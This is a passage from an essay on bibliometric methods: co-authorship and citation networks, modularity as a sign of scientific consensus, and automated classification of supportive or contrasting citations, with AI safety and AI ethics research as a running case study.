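Even a large, well-measured gap in co-authorship between the two groups could have several causes. They may work on different problems. If one group studies how a robot can explore a room without breaking things, and the other studies whether lending software treats women fairly, neither has much reason to write with the other. They may also neglect each other's work, with both groups trying to explain models' decisions but neither reading the other's methods. Or they may be in a dispute, in which researchers read each other closely and publish attacks but rarely write papers with the people they are attacking.

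A field is fragmented only when its groups neglect each other, and a question is contested when people actively dispute it. A division of labour may involve neither. Citation clusters, likewise, may be specialties rather than camps. Roytburg and Miller accept that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation and can miss how researchers influence each other through reading. They chose it over citations because citations are a noisy sign of how readers received a work.

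Roytburg and Miller compare their network only with randomised versions of itself. It would also be useful to compare it with a pair of specialties not known to be in dispute, such as speech recognition and image recognition. If researchers in those fields also had 83 percent of their links within their own specialty, the figure for safety and ethics could be explained without a schism.

### A network of safety researchers alone

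A smaller study shows how much the choice of papers matters. For *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), social science PhD students hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They wanted the works that practitioners consider canonical, so they started with landmark papers, searched for others by prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

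More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers but were much less central. People with several affiliations made up less than 10 percent of the authors but over 60 percent of those who most often lay on the shortest paths between others. Many of these people had moved between universities and companies. The students concluded that AI safety is a "trading zone" more than a unified field, with different kinds of institution exchanging knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy.

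The finding about affiliations has a weakness like the one in Roytburg and Miller's homophily result. If someone has only one paper in the corpus, their co-authors are all linked to each other, so no shortest path between other researchers needs to pass through that person. Someone with one paper also has little chance to show a second affiliation. Lying on shortest paths and having more than one affiliation both depend on having written several papers, so they would tend to go together even if moving between institutions made no difference.

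Readers objected mainly to the sample. One pointed out that MATS alone, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the publication lists of similar organisations would bring the corpus to 400 or 500. Such programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, and their fellows may list the university where they are studying, which could partly explain why universities look central. Another noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had been cited by about 5,000 papers, far more than any canon contains.

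Thieser, who posted the study, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked readers which other sources would balance it. The students had avoided keywords because they feared distorting a field with such varied participants. But a canon also distorts the results, because searching for more papers by prominent people brings in papers that share authors with those already chosen, which makes the network look better connected. The corpus also has about nine different authors per paper, compared with about three in Roytburg and Miller's, and each long author list links many people at once.

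Both studies found a few people on a large share of the paths. Roytburg and Miller interpreted these people as a fragile link between two estranged fields, while the students interpreted them as what holds one field together. A network of authors isn't enough to show which description is right, which requires evidence about the papers' content.

### What the papers say about each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some in their map of safety and ethics papers, which they posted in March 2026 and revised in October. A language model scored each paper on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper takes up the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. High and low scores give four modes:

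| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 3,370 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Nearly all of the papers (95.4 percent) are disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to it, and most of the rest mention it only in passing.

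The result is probably sound, though the human check on it was weak. At first the human scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them convincing, so the higher agreement they report is not independent. They also checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. Even if that sample contained no errors, about 3 percent of all disengaged papers, or roughly 100, could still be misclassified. That is a lot compared with the 163 engaged papers, but more than nine in ten papers would still be disengaged.

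A paper may be disengaged from the other field because of a division of labour or because of neglect, and its subjects help show which. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for each field and recorded which lists each paper's subjects came from. In disengaged ethics papers, 17 percent of the subjects came from the safety lists, and in disengaged safety papers, 28 percent came from the ethics lists. Most of the subjects therefore belonged to the paper's own field, and for these a division of labour is enough to explain the disengagement. Neglect is possible where the subjects came from the other field's lists.

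The two fields share some central problems. Both study how to explain what a model does, though ethics researchers worry that people cannot act on the explanations, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the model. Researchers in both fields doubt whether benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, measure what they are meant to. They also try to find out what people value and to make systems act accordingly.

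The two fields engage each other most directly over values, both when they cooperate and when they clash. About 31 percent of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might use a safety method to decide whose values a system should follow, while a confrontational paper might deny that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers discusses remedies for attacks and other technical failures, compared with 20 percent of disengaged papers.

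Shared subjects don't show whether two fields are cooperating. In confrontational papers, 30 percent of the subjects in ethics papers came from the safety field's lists, and 57 percent of the subjects in safety papers came from the ethics field's lists. The figures for bridging and coexisting papers were only slightly different, at 33 to 39 percent for ethics papers and 56 to 61 percent for safety papers.

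Open dispute is also rare and one-sided. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack, and others argued that talk of future catastrophe hides present harm. Dascal held that a controversy requires texts that criticise and answer each other, but this literature contains mostly criticism. The answers may be on forums or social media, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out.

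### A schism or two specialties?

Roytburg and Miller believe that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and that researchers should remove them. They recommend tests that measure both a model's fairness and its resistance to attack, joint conference tracks, and exchanging methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability tools to audit a model for bias, and safety researchers could borrow ways of involving the public in deciding which values a system should follow.

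Separate conferences, which have been blamed for part of the divide, are a weak explanation for it. Silva and Oduro found that 97 percent of safety papers and 66 percent of ethics papers appeared at the same seven general conferences on machine learning and language. The share of ethics papers at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40 percent in 2020–22 to 32 percent in 2023–25.

Differences in method are a better explanation, and they support the view that safety and ethics are two specialties. In Silva and Oduro's data, 38 percent of safety papers examined the inside of a model, compared with 2 percent of ethics papers. About 10 percent of ethics papers used data from human participants, compared with 1 percent of safety papers. People with such different skills could respect each other's work and still rarely write together.

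Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on the problems the fields share, which doesn't require the two communities to merge. But they set aside conflicts in which the two sides' goals are incompatible, and they warn that looking for common ground can make confrontation seem less useful than it is. Silva and Oduro would probably object to calling the fields specialties. In their view, the definition of catastrophe in safety research excludes harm to Black people, and dividing the work between the fields would leave that definition in place.

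Silva and Oduro's best evidence is a handful of papers on toxicity filters and alignment training, which found that methods meant to make models safer harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers have reason to care about the side effects of their own methods, but these papers presented the problem as one of ethics, and of 2,182 safety abstracts, only eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly a result of Silva and Oduro's rules, which put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. They also read only abstracts, so they would have missed any safety paper that discussed the findings only in its main text. The reference lists of later safety papers on toxicity filters would show whether safety researchers had used this work or overlooked it.

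## Can the shape of a citation network show consensus?

Judges, officials and journalists who want to know whether scientists agree usually have to ask experts, who may be parties to the dispute. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, proposed a method that relies only on who cites whom. They gathered the papers on a single question and measured how strongly the citations divided the papers into groups. If the divisions weakened over time, they concluded that researchers were approaching consensus. The method doesn't require reading the papers, so an outsider could in principle use it to follow a technical dispute about AI as easily as one about cancer.

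### Black boxes

The method builds on Bruno Latour's idea that accepted scientific claims are like black boxes, the engineer's term for a device treated only in terms of what goes in and what comes out. Researchers use these claims without reopening the work that established them. A doctor testing nicotine patches today might write that smoking causes lung cancer and cite just one report, while a doctor writing in 1955 would have had to defend the claim.

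Shwed and Bearman looked in citation networks for closed boxes, or claims that researchers no longer dispute. They expected each side of a dispute to cite mostly its own work. Once researchers accept a claim, people in many specialties can cite the same few sources for it, and these citations link the specialties. For example, a geneticist who studies lung tumours and an epidemiologist who counts them may both cite these sources even if their work has little else in common.

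### From citations to a curve

Adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, repeated the procedure on a new question and described it in detail:

1. Search a database for papers on the question. To find out whether ultraviolet light causes cancer, Shwed and Bearman combined words such as "solar" and "tanning" with words such as "cancer" and "melanoma".
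2. Link the papers by direct citation, and build a separate network for each of a series of overlapping periods. The length of a period is the median age of the references. If half of them are to works no more than four years old, each period covers four years.
3. Divide each network into communities, which is another word for clusters. Adams and Light used an algorithm that repeatedly removes the link lying on the most shortest paths between papers, so that the network comes apart where its groups are most weakly joined.
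4. Calculate the modularity of the division, Q, and divide it by the logarithm of the number of papers, N.
5. Plot the result over time. A high score suggests rivalry, a falling score suggests that consensus is forming, and a score that stays low suggests that researchers have reached it.

The quantity on the plot is therefore

scaled modularity = Q ÷ log N

Modularity depends partly on network size, so dividing it by log N is meant to make early and late periods comparable. With natural logarithms, a period with 100 papers and a modularity of 0.6 gets a score of 0.13. If modularity fell to 0.3 with the same number of papers, the score would fall to 0.065.

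Even if the theory is right, the curve shows only that researchers agree. Somebody still has to read papers to find out what they agree on.

### Smoking, coffee, climate and vaccines

The project's final report, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, describes tests on six claims by then considered facts and two still contested. The facts included that smoking causes cancer, that coffee does not, and that human activity is changing the climate. The contested claims were that mobile phones cause cancer and that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism.

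Shwed and Bearman distinguished three trajectories. In a *spiral*, an early rivalry ends quickly and researchers move on to new questions that build on the answer. The literature grows, but new papers link back to a common core, so the score stays low. Their example was climate research, and Adams and Light describe a similar curve for ultraviolet light and cancer. In a *cyclical* trajectory, researchers keep returning to the same question without settling it for good. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman 2012) gives smoking research in the 1950s as an example. In a *flat* trajectory, researchers keep answering irrelevant objections from critics outside science. Shwed and Bearman put research on vaccines and autism in this category, so its place among the contested claims reflected a public dispute more than a scientific one.

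One way to check the curves is to compare them with the dates when expert bodies declared a question answered. Adams and Light describe where four such reports fell:

| Expert report | State of the curve at the time |
|---|---|
| US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, 1964 | Had not yet settled at a low level |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1995 | Had just finished its steep fall |
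| International Agency for Research on Cancer on ultraviolet light, which they date to 1997 | Had just finished its steep fall |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2007 | Had been low for some time |

Two of the reports came just as the curve reached its low level, which is encouraging. But an official report can come long before or long after researchers make up their minds, so the comparison is only a rough test of the method's dates.

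The smoking network was also surprising because it showed strong divisions in the 1970s, years after the Surgeon General's report. Interviews linked these divisions to scientists who had been working on a safer cigarette. In *Robust Science*, Shwed (2015) returned to this literature, combining citation analysis with a reading of the texts, and found that the work on a safer cigarette, a collaboration with the tobacco industry, had put researchers on the path to discovering the dangers of passive smoking.

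The project counted the 1970s as a time of scientific contestation. But at least some of the division in the citation network probably came from researchers who had accepted that cigarettes were dangerous and had begun trying to make safer ones. It took interviews and close reading to find out what they had been doing.

Coffee is a difficult case for the opposite reason. The project report describes the claim that coffee does not cause cancer as accepted and uncontested. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed coffee as a possible cause of bladder cancer in 1991 and did not withdraw that classification until 2016. Either the agency disagreed with researchers, or the network barely reflected a doubt that some experts took seriously.

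Eight questions are also too few to show how often the method goes wrong. To use the odds calculation from the first section, an observer would need to know how often a low score appears when scientists still disagree. If the vaccine dispute was mainly a public one, the only current scientific dispute on the list was the one over mobile phones, though the early years of the smoking debate add some evidence.

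### Hostile citations and harmless divisions

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark published an objection in 2012, in the same journal as the original article. Traag repeated the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and Dynamical Models for Communities and Reputation in Social Networks*. The critics accepted that most scientific citations signal agreement, but denied that the hostile minority of citations could safely be ignored, or that groups which rarely cite each other must be rivals.

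On the second point, they distinguished *thematic* communities, whose members work on the same subject, from *positional* ones, whose members take the same side. Scientists cite papers they find relevant, including papers they think are wrong. Citation clusters are therefore more likely to be thematic, and a lack of citations between two clusters may mean only that their members have different interests.

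To find positional communities, an analyst has to mark each link as friendly or hostile, which produces a *signed network*. Giving hostile links a weight of −1 and using the ordinary modularity formula doesn't work. If the friendly and hostile links balance, for example, their total weight is zero and the formula divides by zero. Traag's solution scores the two kinds of link separately and subtracts one result from the other:

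score = sum over clusters of [L⁺ − γ⁺(d⁺)²/4m⁺] − sum over clusters of [L⁻ − γ⁻(d⁻)²/4m⁻]

The letters mean the same as in ordinary modularity, with a plus sign marking friendly links and a minus sign marking hostile ones. A division scores well if its clusters contain more friendly links and fewer hostile links than expected by chance.

In the earlier network of two triangles joined by a link from C to D, suppose that C builds on D's work but that its links to A and B are attacks. Ordinary modularity ignores this difference and keeps C with A and B. With both γ values at 1, the signed score is 1.1 for that division and 2.6 for one that moves C in with D, E and F, so the signed method groups C with the paper it builds on.

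The critics then ran three tests. The first used Shwed and Bearman's data on ultraviolet light and a set of smoking papers that the critics collected by the same procedure. They did not know which citations were hostile, and Traag considered it infeasible to find out, because they would have had to learn the language of cancer research and read thousands of papers. Instead, they picked 5 or 10 percent of the links at random, made them negative and looked for communities again, repeating this 100 times for each year.

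They measured how closely each new division matched the original using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical divisions and 0 for unrelated ones. The algorithm makes some random choices, so they also reran it without changing any links. Making 5 percent of the links negative changed the communities more than rerunning the algorithm did, and making 10 percent negative changed them further. Traag argued that real hostile citations would have a bigger effect because they would be concentrated between particular groups. That is plausible, but nobody could check it without reading the citations.

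The second test tracked the communities in smoking research from 1977 to 2000 and identified words that were common in one community's abstracts but rare in the others'. Some communities focused on a type of cancer, such as breast, pancreatic or colon cancer. Others focused on particular genes or on two cancer-causing chemicals linked to tobacco. Most communities were fairly stable and grew over time. This looks like specialisation, as the critics said, but a list of distinctive words, like the text maps described earlier, is a poor way to find rival camps.

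For the third test, the critics used a debate on the integration of minorities, made up of 149 long articles that two Dutch newspapers published between the murders of the politician Pim Fortuyn in May 2002 and the film-maker Theo van Gogh in November 2004. Uitermark had already read the articles' 1,779 references to other people and organisations and judged 318 to be positive, 930 neutral and 531 negative. The critics dropped the neutral references and analysed the largest connected part of the network, which had 323 members.

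Treating every remaining reference as positive produced several dense groups. Distinguishing positive from negative references produced two large camps. One consisted mostly of people who argued against stigmatising Muslims and other minorities, and most members of the other saw mass migration and radical Islam as a threat to the Netherlands. The two ways of dividing the network had a similarity of only 0.34. The camps also made many references to each other, most of them hostile.

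This case shows that opponents can refer to each other constantly, but it is extreme, because 63 percent of the references with a clear tone were negative. Scientists criticise each other much less often in print, so marking references as positive or negative would probably make less difference in a scientific literature.

### What each side established

In their reply, Shwed and Bearman said that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in their procedure. They used the communities to gauge how important the divisions were to the network as a whole, not to decide which side anyone was on. They also called the proposed remedy self-defeating, because it requires somebody to judge whether a citation is friendly or hostile, and the method was meant to avoid such expert judgement.

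The reply largely answers the first test. That experiment showed that hostile links can change which community a paper belongs to, but Shwed and Bearman drew their conclusions from the trend in modularity, not from community membership. The critics would have needed to show that the trend could be misleading. The point about expert judgement is also sound, though limited, and Traag's remark about having to read thousands of papers supports it.

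However, the reply doesn't rescue the inference from low modularity to agreement. New citations between two groups lower modularity even if they are attacks, as in the earlier example of the two triangles. Modularity also ignores whether the groups are in dispute at all, which leaves four possibilities:

| | Few citations between groups | Many citations between groups |
|---|---|---|
| **No dispute between the groups** | Specialties with different subjects | Researchers building on shared answers |
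| **The groups disagree** | Rivals who ignore each other | Rivals who argue in print |

Modularity measures engagement, so it helps to tell the columns apart, but not the rows. Shwed and Bearman assumed that engagement also shows agreement. The method works if most disputes belong in the bottom left cell and most settled questions in the top right. It is therefore most likely to misclassify argument as consensus when a question is contested.

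The journal impact factor measures how often a journal's articles are cited. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that the modularity of the citation network for research on the impact factor fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s, and takes this as a sign that the development of such indicators had somewhat consolidated. The publication of a handbook and an influential textbook at about the same time supports that view. But the use of the impact factor remained controversial. In 2012 a group of editors and publishers drew up the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which urges institutions not to judge individual researchers by it. Researchers may have agreed on how to calculate such indicators while still disagreeing about whether to use them, and a single modularity score cannot show which of the two they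 agreed on.

### Children of same-sex parents

Adams and Light tried the method on the question of how children fare with same-sex parents, where people disputed whether researchers had reached a consensus. In 2013, when the US Supreme Court was considering two cases about same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said there was "considerable disagreement" among sociologists on the question. Professional associations had told the court that research found no differences between these children and others.

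Adams and Light searched Web of Science and found 21,369 items. They removed papers from before 1966 and those with no useful citation data, which left 19,430. Scaled modularity was high in periods ending before the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. They took this pattern to be a spiral and concluded that a consensus existed. They date the consensus to some time after the mid-1990s in one place and to the early twenty-first century in another.

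To find out what researchers agreed on, they read highly cited papers from four points on the curve. Papers from the period ending in 1985 relied mostly on interviews with small samples and had mixed results. By 1990, researchers were comparing children of lesbian single mothers with children of other single mothers, to avoid mistaking the effects of divorce for effects of the mother's sexuality. These studies began to find no differences. In the periods ending in 2000 and 2010, the highly cited papers overwhelmingly agreed that there were no differences, and the few exceptions found advantages for the children of same-sex parents.

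The reading is good evidence for the consensus, but the curve adds less evidence than it seems to. The search had also brought in studies of children who were gay, comparisons of twins of the same sex, and studies comparing children with their parent of the same sex. To check whether this mattered, Adams and Light started from the works cited in three briefs to the court and in a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, and followed their citations outwards. One step gave 523 papers, two steps 1,667 and three steps 2,912.

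All three smaller networks produced a similar curve, which Adams and Light took as a sign that the result was robust. But the 523 papers closest to the question make up less than 3 percent of the full corpus. If a corpus made up mostly of other research shows the same fall, the fall may have causes unrelated to this question, such as the growth of the literature. The fall also came later in the networks closest to the core, so the date of the consensus depended on which papers were counted. A useful control would have been to plot the same curve for an unrelated topic in family research that grew at a similar rate.

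The choice of core documents may also have favoured agreement, since the briefs and the statement all claimed that a consensus existed. Their references did include the best-known dissenter, the sociologist Mark Regnerus, whose 2012 study reported worse outcomes. Adams and Light remark that supporters of the consensus cited such work solely to debunk it. In a network that doesn't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones, each rebuttal ties Regnerus more closely to the majority. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark had warned about this kind of citation, though Regnerus's study appeared too late to have much effect on a curve that ended in early 2013.

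### Two decades of HIV research

A few months earlier, the same two researchers had used modularity for a different purpose in *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* (Adams and Light, 2014). The paper examined all 16,907 articles, letters and notes published up to the end of 2008 in *AIDS* and *JAIDS*, two leading HIV journals. They used bibliographic coupling instead of direct citation, divided the literature into four-year periods and tracked its modularity over two decades.

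Overall, modularity rose. Adams and Light attributed the rise to researchers drawing increasingly on the literature of their own discipline, after early years in which people from different disciplines had worked together on shared topics. The three largest communities in the combined network corresponded closely to clinical research, basic science, and social and epidemiological research. This explanation is much more reasonable than growing disagreement among HIV researchers, because modularity rose during the years in which combinations of drugs made a usually fatal infection treatable.

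Shwed and Bearman could fairly answer that their method is for literature on a single question, while these journals covered all of HIV research. But then the method depends heavily on which papers are chosen, because a search wide enough to find every paper on a question will often include papers from several specialties.

The pattern varied by topic even within this field. Of 30 topics that software identified in the abstracts, 17, including vaccine development, were concentrated in one community. Others, such as drug resistance, were spread over several communities that drew on different literatures. Researchers in one of these communities might have missed useful findings from another, but the split doesn't show that they disagreed.

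The rise in modularity had one sharp interruption, a drop in both journals after they began to label articles as basic, clinical, or social and epidemiological science in 1999 (the date given in the main text). On Shwed and Bearman's theory, this drop would look like a sudden move towards consensus. Adams and Light attribute it mainly to a reduction in the number of communities, not to more contact between them.

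A simple case shows how that can happen. If a network has k communities of equal size, its modularity at γ = 1 is

Q = share of links inside communities − 1/k

Suppose 60 percent of links fall inside communities and 40 percent cross between them. Q is about 0.49 with nine communities and about 0.43 with six. An analyst who saw only the fall in Q might think the groups had drawn closer together, even though the share of links between them had not changed.

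The timing suggests the labels contributed to the drop, although the study doesn't establish how. They might have changed which articles the journals received or accepted. A change in editorial practice is a more likely cause than a sudden agreement about HIV in both journals at once.

### What rapid growth would do to the score

Kirchner and colleagues, Roytburg and Miller, and Georgetown's researchers did not use Shwed and Bearman's procedure in their studies of AI safety research. The earlier applications that Adams and Light list concern other subjects, such as smoking and a genetic disorder. Anyone who applied the procedure to a dispute about alignment would have to deal with the field's very fast growth.

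Dividing by log N could by itself produce an apparent consensus. If modularity had stayed at 0.5 while the LessWrong count of yearly safety papers rose from nine to 999, the scaled score would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.07, a drop of 68 percent. Adams and Light would have left out a starting year with so few papers, because the score is unstable at that size. But growth from 100 papers to 1,000 would still lower the score by a third, even if the divisions between groups had not changed.

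It therefore matters whether Shwed and Bearman scaled their scores. Traag says they used raw modularity. Adams and Light say they scaled it, citing both the 2010 article and a later one by Shwed, and followed the procedure closely enough to repeat it, so their account is probably right. Raw scores would avoid this problem but would still depend on network size, which the scaling was supposed to correct.

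Raw modularity can also fall as a network grows. *Evaluating a European knowledge hub on climate change in agriculture* tracked a co-author network that grew from 1,439 people in 2008–2010 to 2,515 in 2012–2014. Links per author rose from about 3.5 to 5.3, and modularity fell from 0.85 to 0.76. In simulated networks with randomly placed links, modularity fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same years. The random networks had no communities to reconcile, so their decline came from the greater density of links. Much of the decline in the real network could have the same cause. Dividing by log N would make the problem worse here, turning an 11 percent fall into a 17 percent one.

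Citation networks in AI safety could become denser in a similar way, since a paper published in 2026 has many more safety papers to cite than one published in 2019. Newcomers on different sides of a dispute may also cite the same few landmark papers in their introductions. These citations would connect groups that otherwise have little contact, so modularity would fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

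Growth can also raise modularity, since newcomers may found new specialties. In a network of equal communities, modularity rises with the number of communities if the share of links inside them stays the same. If 60 percent of links are internal, going from three communities to nine raises modularity from about 0.27 to 0.49. Whether modularity for AI safety as a whole rose or fell would depend on which effects of growth were stronger, and none of them requires a change in what researchers believe.

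The length of the periods causes another problem. In a field that mostly cites recent work, the median reference might be only two years old, so each network would cover two years. About half of all references would be older than that. If a company reported a safety test in 2023 and a critic published a full rebuttal in 2026, no network would contain both papers. Longer periods would include both, but they would also mix early opinions with later ones.

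An analyst could correct for some of this by comparing each period's network with random networks that have the same number of papers and the same number of links for each paper. The analyst could also track a second topic that had grown at the same rate and for which other evidence showed whether researchers agreed. If modularity fell just as fast in a literature whose researchers still openly disagreed, a fall in the alignment literature would not be evidence of consensus.

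## Can citations be read as agreement or disagreement?

A citation network records that one paper cites another, but not why. The reason usually appears in the citation context, the sentences around the citation. Analysts use these sentences to label each citation, either by hand or with software. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels. A citation is *supporting* if the cited work offers evidence, methods or findings in line with the citing paper's own claims. It is *contrasting* if the cited work is a rival approach, a contradictory finding or a baseline that the citing paper improves on. It is *mentioning* if the author cites the work only for background, definitions or general acknowledgement.

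Accurate labels could provide the positive and negative links that a signed network needs. They would also show whether the citations between two clusters were criticism.

The right label often depends on more than one sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a paper on compressing text describes an existing family of methods as more efficient, which sounds like praise. The next sentence begins with "However" and explains what those methods cannot do, so the citation counts as contrasting. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes an experiment by Athar and Teufel on 1,741 citations, in which software lost information, especially about criticism, when it read one sentence instead of four. A citation can also need two labels, as when an author adopts a paper's method but rejects its conclusion. *MultiCite* (Lauscher, Ko and colleagues,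 2021) allows for both problems in a collection of 12,653 citation contexts, which can span several sentences and carry several labels.

### Searching for the language of disagreement

The largest study of disagreement between papers used a list of phrases instead of a trained classifier. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Lamers, Boyack and colleagues searched 145 million sentences with citations, from nearly 4.8 million articles in Elsevier journals. They looked for two kinds of disagreement. In paper-level disagreement, an author reports a result incompatible with the cited one, such as finding that coffee does not cause cancer when an earlier study found that it does. In community-level disagreement, an author notes that researchers disagree about whether coffee causes cancer, without taking a side.

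Their search had four steps:

1. They chose 13 signal terms, such as "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", and included variants of each.
2. They chose four sets of filter terms, for studies, ideas, methods and results. They searched for each signal term alone and within four words of each filter set, which made 65 searches.
3. Two coders judged about 50 random sentences from each search, over 3,000 in all, without seeing the surrounding text. They agreed on 85.5 percent of them.
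4. They kept the 23 searches for which both coders had accepted at least 80 percent of the sentences.

These searches found 455,625 sentences, or 0.31 percent of the total. The rate varied tenfold between fields:

| Field | Citation sentences that signal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
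| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

The overall rate is surely too low, because Lamers and colleagues excluded many real disagreements to avoid counting false ones. Without the filters and the 80 percent rule, the 13 signal terms matched about 3 percent of sentences, ten times as many as with them, but many of those matches were false. For instance, when "contrast" appeared without a filter term, only one sentence in five expressed disagreement.

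Lamers and colleagues put more trust in the differences between fields, but even these depend partly on vocabulary. Political scientists study debates and conflicts, so their papers contain those words even when nobody is disagreeing. Computer scientists can reject an older method by reporting that a new one scores higher, without using any of the listed words. The 0.06 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that computer scientists agree with each other. The corpus also contains only one publisher's journals, while much AI research appears at conferences.

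Up to two-thirds of the sentences contained a form of "controversy" or "debate". Authors probably use these words more often to report a dispute than to take part in one, so the method is better at finding contested questions than at showing who disagrees with whom.

Lamers and colleagues also found that being disputed hardly changes how often people cite a paper. In the year after a paper first appeared in a disagreement sentence, it received 3.03 citations on average, compared with an expected 3.08. Readers would therefore be unable to tell from yearly citation counts that researchers had begun to dispute a paper.

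### Language models as readers

Language models can use a citation's whole context instead of looking for fixed phrases. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the citations in 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. The model labelled 21 percent as supporting, 19 percent as contrasting and 60 percent as mentioning. Three people then labelled 90 of the sentences. Judged by the majority of their labels, 67 percent of the citations the model labelled contrasting were contrasting (precision), and the model found 80 percent of the contrasting citations (recall).

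The recall figure is probably too high for ordinary papers, where most citations are mentions. The published scores are consistent with a sample containing equal numbers from each of the model's three labels, and they imply that the model missed about five contrasting citations. If it labelled all five as mentions, they would represent a much larger share of the full set, and recall there would be only about 55 percent. If it labelled them all as supporting, recall would be nearly 80 percent. The lower end is more likely, because when Liu and colleagues tried a second model, it disagreed with the first mostly about which citations were mere mentions.

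In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), Bezerra and Amancio found a similar bias towards neutral labels. They tested eight freely available language models on ACL-ARC, a standard set of citations with six labels, including "background" and "comparison or contrast". One of the two strongest models labelled 43 of 80 comparison-or-contrast citations as background, but got 148 of 164 background citations right. The 80 cases appear to be 20 sentences, each classified four times with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, so the error rate is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a classifier with this bias makes a literature look more neutral than it is.

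Smaller models trained on labelled citations did better. The usual measure, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results so that rare labels count as much as common ones. In Bezerra and Amancio's tests on ACL-ARC, the best prompted model scored 0.62 and the best trained one 0.70. Vodička, Šmíd and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification*, reached 0.73 by training the model Falcon 7B. They also built a dataset that separates criticising and contradicting citations from neutral ones. This is more useful for studying disputes, since an author can compare two methods without disputing either.

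Labelling citations reliably requires the full text of papers, not just their titles, abstracts and reference lists. When Bezerra and Amancio gave a model only the abstracts of the citing and cited papers, without the citation sentence, its macro-F1 on ACL-ARC fell from about 0.6 to between 0.20 and 0.26.

Some disagreements are harder still to detect because authors never name the position they hold. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, studied whether cognitive scientists treat Bayesian models, which update beliefs by the rules of probability, as descriptions of the mind or only as useful mathematics. Three language models rated 6,858 quotations from 210 articles on a seven-band scale. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, their ratings scored 0.83 for the two most common bands but 0.14 for the three ambiguous ones in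 the middle. The gap is partly arithmetic, since the two common bands lie near opposite ends of the scale and are easy to tell apart. Still, the models' ratings may agree well overall but differ on the cautious authors in between.

Only 1.4 percent of the articles stayed within a single band, and 59.5 percent spanned four or more, so giving each paper one position would misrepresent most of them. Agreement between models can also come from a shared shortcut. Under an earlier version of the instructions, agreement was high partly because the models nearly always chose the middle score of a band.

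Language models may also be changing citations. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from papers and had six models write replacements. Between 11 and 17 percent of the new citations were contrasting, compared with 19 percent of the originals. When the original was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting only 35 to 51 percent of the time. For example, one author cited evidence that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 replaced this with a sentence citing evidence that language models can develop such an ability.

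The models had to predict the missing sentence from the sentences around it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a researcher tells a model what to argue. But if many researchers use models to draft their literature reviews, contrasting citations could become rarer even though nobody changed their mind, and an analyst could mistake this for growing consensus.

### Why rare disputes are hard to count

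Suppose that 2 percent of 1,000 citations dispute the work they cite. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity (recall) and 95 percent specificity would find 18 of the 20 disputes. It would also wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 980 citations, or 49. Only 18 of the 67 flagged citations, or 27 percent, would be disputes.

The same classifier does much better or worse at other rates:

| Citations that dispute | Disputes found per 1,000 citations | False alarms per 1,000 | Flags that are correct |
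|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 171 | 41 | 81% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.8% | 7 | 50 | 13% |
| 0.31% | 3 | 50 | 5% |

Each of these rates is close to a published estimate. Liu and colleagues' 19 percent includes every baseline that a paper improves on. Lamers and colleagues, who found 0.31 percent, cite earlier studies that found 2.4 percent for "negative" references and 0.8 percent for "disputing" ones. The highest estimate is about sixty times the lowest, mostly because the researchers counted different things and searched more or less strictly. A classifier that works well for the broad category could be nearly useless for the narrow one.

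An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 6 percent instead of 5, the same 67 flags would mean that only 0.8 percent of citations were disputes. Measuring a false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes far more than 90 hand-labelled sentences.

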